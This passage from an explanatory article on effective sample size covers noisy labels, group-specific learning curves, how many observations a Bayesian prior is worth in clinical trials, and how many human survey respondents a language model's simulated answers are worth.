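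Ignoring the flips would make the diagnostic model's error rate look like 26% instead of 10%. After the correction, the records are equivalent to 70 clean ones, but only about 29 if the model is wrong 3% of the time, because the flips then far outnumber the real mistakes. The correction also assumes that the flips are independent of the model's mistakes. A model trained on labels from the same process may have learned some of that process's errors, and would then look more accurate than it is.

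The shift also depends on the question. If illness is more common in the records by the same amount for men and women, the shift cancels out of the gap between them. With corrected labels, the records would then have an effective sample size of about 160 for estimating that gap, with no ceiling as more records are added.

The investigator could also drop the weights. If city and country people had the same disease rate, the unweighted estimate would have an effective sample size of 178 instead of 114. She can't count on that, so she keeps the weights and accepts a less precise estimate to avoid a possible bias.

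### Groups that learn from other groups' records

So far the group's own records have been the only source of information about it. A model trained on several groups also learns from the others. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe the error for a group by a formula that extends the learning curve of Chen, Johansson and Sontag:

group error ≈ A × (group's own records)^(−p) + B × (all records)^(−q) + floor

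A, B, the exponents and the floor come from fitting the formula to a model trained on many subsets of the data. The paper's simplest example is a linear model in which all groups share the same slopes but have different starting levels. Every group's records help estimate the slopes, but only a group's own records help estimate its starting level.

Suppose there are 20 features and 5,000 records, 50 of them from the group, and the model fits a separate level for the group but the same slopes for everyone. Relative to the noise variance, the error from limited data is roughly 1/50 for the level plus 20/5,000 for the slopes, or 0.024. A model trained on the group alone would have to learn 21 quantities and would need about 875 records (21/0.024) to do as well. The group's effective sample size is therefore about 875, and adding other people's records could raise it to at most 1,050. If the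 group's slopes were different, sharing slopes would cause an error that no amount of other people's data would remove.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five data sets. For photographs of animals and vehicles, only a group's own images mattered, and quadrupling them roughly halved the part of the error that depended on them. For skin lesions, younger patients' images barely improved predictions for patients aged 55 and over, but older patients' images did improve predictions for younger patients. For book reviews, online courses and census incomes, the total number of records mattered more.

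Some of these fits are imprecise. For reviews of fantasy books, the exponent on the group's own records was 0.02, so ten times as many reviews would cut that term by less than 5%, which makes it hard to distinguish from a constant floor.

The formula also gives the best mix of records when the total is fixed. If the constants are the same for every group and p is 1, each group's share of the records should be proportional to the square root of its share of the population. With two groups, one that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the training records, even if the only aim is a low average error over everyone. This is because the first few records from a small group reduce that error more than a few extra from a large one. So a training set with the same proportions as the population generally doesn't give the lowest average error.

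Rolf and colleagues tried to use the formula to plan data collection. They drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, fitted the curves, and used them to choose the mix for a larger sample that would minimise the higher of the two genres' errors. On average, this mix did better than both an equal split and the population's proportions. But the recommendations were erratic when the new sample was much larger than the pilot. For 40,000 new reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten repetitions.

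Extra records can also make a model worse, which the formula doesn't allow for. In the skin-lesion data, 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from one study that contained only benign lesions. When that study was left out of training, the model's chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one rose from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies. No positive effective sample size describes those 7,401 images, at least for that model and test.

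Another of their results shows a weakness in Kish's formula, in which unequal weights always lower the effective sample size. They prove that the best weight for a group is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the loss within it. Suppose the standard deviation of a model's loss is three times as large among women as among men, and each sex makes up half the target population. An investigator who samples 750 women and 250 men, and gives each man three times the weight of each woman, estimates the average loss as precisely as she would with 1,250 records split evenly between the sexes. Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 750.

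### How many records a prior is worth

A group can also borrow information through a Bayesian prior. Clinical trial designers often build one from earlier trials and then recruit fewer patients, so they need to know how many patients the prior replaces. For a yes-or-no outcome with a Beta(a, b) prior, that number is usually taken to be a + b, since each new patient adds one to that total. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), therefore counts as two patients.

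Other priors have no such obvious count. Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019) compared several definitions in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*. One is the number of observations whose average would have the same variance as the prior. Another, from Morita, Thall and Müller (2008), is the number of observations that must be added to an almost uninformative prior to match the curvature of the original prior's log density at its mean. Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed a third, which divides the curvature of the prior's log density by the information in one observation and averages this ratio over the prior.

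The table applies the three definitions to a measurement with a variance of 100. A normal prior with a variance of 1 would count as 100 observations under all of them.

| Prior for the average | Same variance | Curvature at the mean | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with heavy tails (Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom) | 33 | 133 | 67 |
| Nearly normal (Student-t, 50 degrees of freedom) | 96 | 102 | 96 |
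| Two equal humps, centred on −2 and 2 | 12.5 | 0 | 13.7 |

The first prior's heavy tails triple its variance, which cuts its variance-based effective sample size to a third. Its peak is sharper than a normal curve's, so the effective sample size based on curvature there is larger. The two-humped prior is flat at its mean, so it contains no information by Morita's definition.

Neuenschwander and colleagues choose between definitions by requiring that observing N more patients raise the effective size by N on average. For the heavy-tailed prior, ten more observations raise the first count from 33 to about 58 and lower Morita's from 133 to about 120, as though collecting data had removed information. The average-curvature count rises from 67 to 77, and Neuenschwander and colleagues prove that it always passes this test.

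That is a good reason to prefer it, but the test doesn't always narrow the choice to one definition. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) applies the test to Gaussian graphical models, which describe which variables are directly related. For these models, the natural count is the prior's degrees of freedom minus a constant, and any definition of that form passes, whatever the constant is. Morita's method also passes.

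The choice of definition can matter in a real trial. A trial of a drug for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, gave placebo to only 6 of its 30 patients because eight earlier trials had already given placebo to 513. Response rates in those 513 patients ranged from 12% to 37% across trials, so their effective sample size was far below 513. Neuenschwander and colleagues calculated it as 36 to 38 when they closely approximated the prior from the earlier trials. Morita's definition gave 26, 57 or 91, depending on the approximation.

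These counts also depend on how similar the analyst assumes the groups to be. In a trial of the cancer drug imatinib, one of ten types of sarcoma had only two patients, neither of whom responded. If the model assumes that all ten types are related, the effective sample size for that type is 54. If it gives each type a 50% chance of being unrelated to the others, the effective sample size is 18.

All these definitions measure how concentrated the analyst's beliefs are, not how far they are from the truth. The prior from the earlier placebo groups has a mean of 26%. If the new trial's true placebo rate were 40%, that mean would be off by 14 percentage points, about the typical error of a random sample of 12 patients, not 38. The prior's wide tails allow for such misses on average, over the trials that the model considers possible.

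### How many people a language model is worth

Some survey researchers now use large language models to simulate respondents, a practice known as silicon sampling. They give a model a demographic profile, ask it to answer as that person would, and repeat this for many profiles. Simulated answers cost almost nothing, so researchers can generate a million of them, and the effective sample size then depends almost entirely on bias.

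Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate the effective sample size from questions that real people have already answered. For each question, they build a confidence interval from the first k simulated answers and check whether it contains the human average. As k grows, the interval narrows around the model's average and begins to miss the human one. They choose the largest k for which the intervals miss on at most 2.5% of the questions, both at that k and at every smaller k. The 2.5% is half their 5% target, to allow for chance error in the human averages. Because they widened the intervals to allow for bias, they divide k by the widening factor to get the number of people.

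They interpret the result by imagining that the model contains a hidden pool of real people and answers each question by picking one at random. Unlimited queries would reveal the pool's average opinion exactly, but the pool is only a small sample of the population.

Huang and colleagues tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, and GPT-4o had the largest effective sample size, about 58 people. On 412 mathematics questions for pupils aged 11 to 14, every model had an effective sample size of about 20 or fewer. They pooled the opinion topics because none had as many as 200 questions, so the estimate of 58 can't be used to tell whether GPT-4o simulates opinions about health better than opinions about crime. The estimate is also for the model with a particular prompt. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that simulated answers change with the order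 and labels of the options.

The comparison between the two subjects is more informative than the head count, because the head count depends on the kind of interval used. Huang and colleagues use a cautious interval that is valid for any sample size and much wider than the ordinary one. If the simulated answers, scored from −1 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.6, their interval for 58 people extends about 0.59 either side of the average. An ordinary 95% interval would extend 0.15 for 58 people, and would be as wide as theirs for about four people. So GPT-4o's typical error is probably much larger than that of a random sample of 58 people, which would make its effective size, as defined earlier by mean squared error, much smaller than 58.

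### Simulated answers for subgroups

An effective sample size for the whole population gives little information about any one group within it. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) estimates the worth of simulations for 20 groups in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, using 36 questions. It also scores the very simple alternative of assuming that each group answers like the country as a whole.

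| Source of the group's answer | Worth in real members of the group |
|---|---|
| The national result | 36 |
| GPT and Claude models, prompted for the group | 21 to 169 |
| The same models, anchored to the national result | 93 to 491 |

Without anchoring, the weakest simulation was less accurate than using the national result for every group, but anchoring made even the weakest more accurate than that. Although the anchored figures are impressive, the surveys date from 2016 to 2022, before any of the models, so the models may have memorised some of the results. On newer polls split by political party, the national result was only as accurate as a random sample of 11 party members, which would typically be off by about 15 points on a question that divides the group evenly.

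Researchers disagree about how models get groups wrong. *Necessary for What?* (2026) cites studies in which models rely on demographic identity more than real opinions warrant and produce caricatures. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found nearly the opposite for the model it studied. Changing the whole identity in the prompt moved that model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and racial attributes were the least reliable. A model could exaggerate or erase the differences between groups and still leave the national average intact.

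Accuracy also differs between groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes a Singaporean study by Tan and colleagues in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), which group is simulated more accurately depends on the measure. The best simulator came slightly closer to the distribution of conservatives' answers than of liberals' (a distance of 0.27 against 0.31), though the uncertainty ranges overlap. But on a concordance score, where 1 is perfect agreement, the result was 0.40 for conservatives and 0.73 for liberals.

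Checking how answers go together requires yet another test. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measure how far real people are from the nearest simulated person. They divide this by the distance from real people to the nearest other real person, so a score of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another human sample would.

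| Source of simulated people | World Values Survey (US) | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models, main settings | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the human percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Answers drawn with their human correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The language models did worse than a procedure that matches the percentages for every question but combines the answers at random. That procedure would be nearly perfect for estimating any single percentage but useless for studying whether, say, religious people are more trusting. Both it and a second procedure, which includes correlations between answers, have an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they used for scoring. More capable models and longer prompts sometimes did as well as the random procedure, but none did as well as the correlated one.

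### One figure or two

The argument for reporting one number is practical. A trial designer has to decide how many patients to recruit, and a buyer of data has to compare sources that differ in size, accuracy and coverage. Both can use a count of clean records directly. To report a single number, the investigator also has to include bias in the calculation. Meng's estimate that 2.3 million poll responses were equivalent to about 400 is memorable because it is one number, and a standard error with a separate warning about bias would be easier to ignore.

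Two groups with the same effective sample size can need different actions, so that figure alone can't settle which group needs more data. A group with 114 clean random records and the group with 1,000 faulty ones at the start of this section both have an effective sample size of 114. Ten times as many records of the same kind would raise the first group's to 1,140 and the second's to 320.

The investigator could instead report that her records are as precise as 160 clean ones and that she suspects a further error of about 2.3 points either way from the shift. A reader can combine these into an effective sample size of 114, but couldn't recover them from 114 alone. A reader who thinks 5 points is more likely can redo the sum and get 55. The 160 comes from the weights and a measured flip rate, while the 2.3 points come from a model of how populations differ, which may not fit this population.

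Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, ask researchers who use simulated respondents to report separate evidence, for each subgroup, on the average answer, the spread of answers, the response to changes in wording and context, and the relationships between answers. They also want tests against what people actually do, since surveys record only what people say. Checking for bias in the average is not enough, because a simulation can get the average right while making a group look far more uniform than it is.

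That is a lot to require of a study meant to estimate one percentage, and small subgroups may have too few real answers to check most of the list. Reporting precision and suspected bias separately adds only one number, so it seems the better default. A single number is adequate once someone has fixed the estimand, the estimator and the amount of data, as the designer of a particular trial has. The precision and suspected bias still apply to only one question. For the gap between men and women, the same investigator might report a precision of 160 and no suspected bias from the shift, if she has reason to think it affects both sexes equally.
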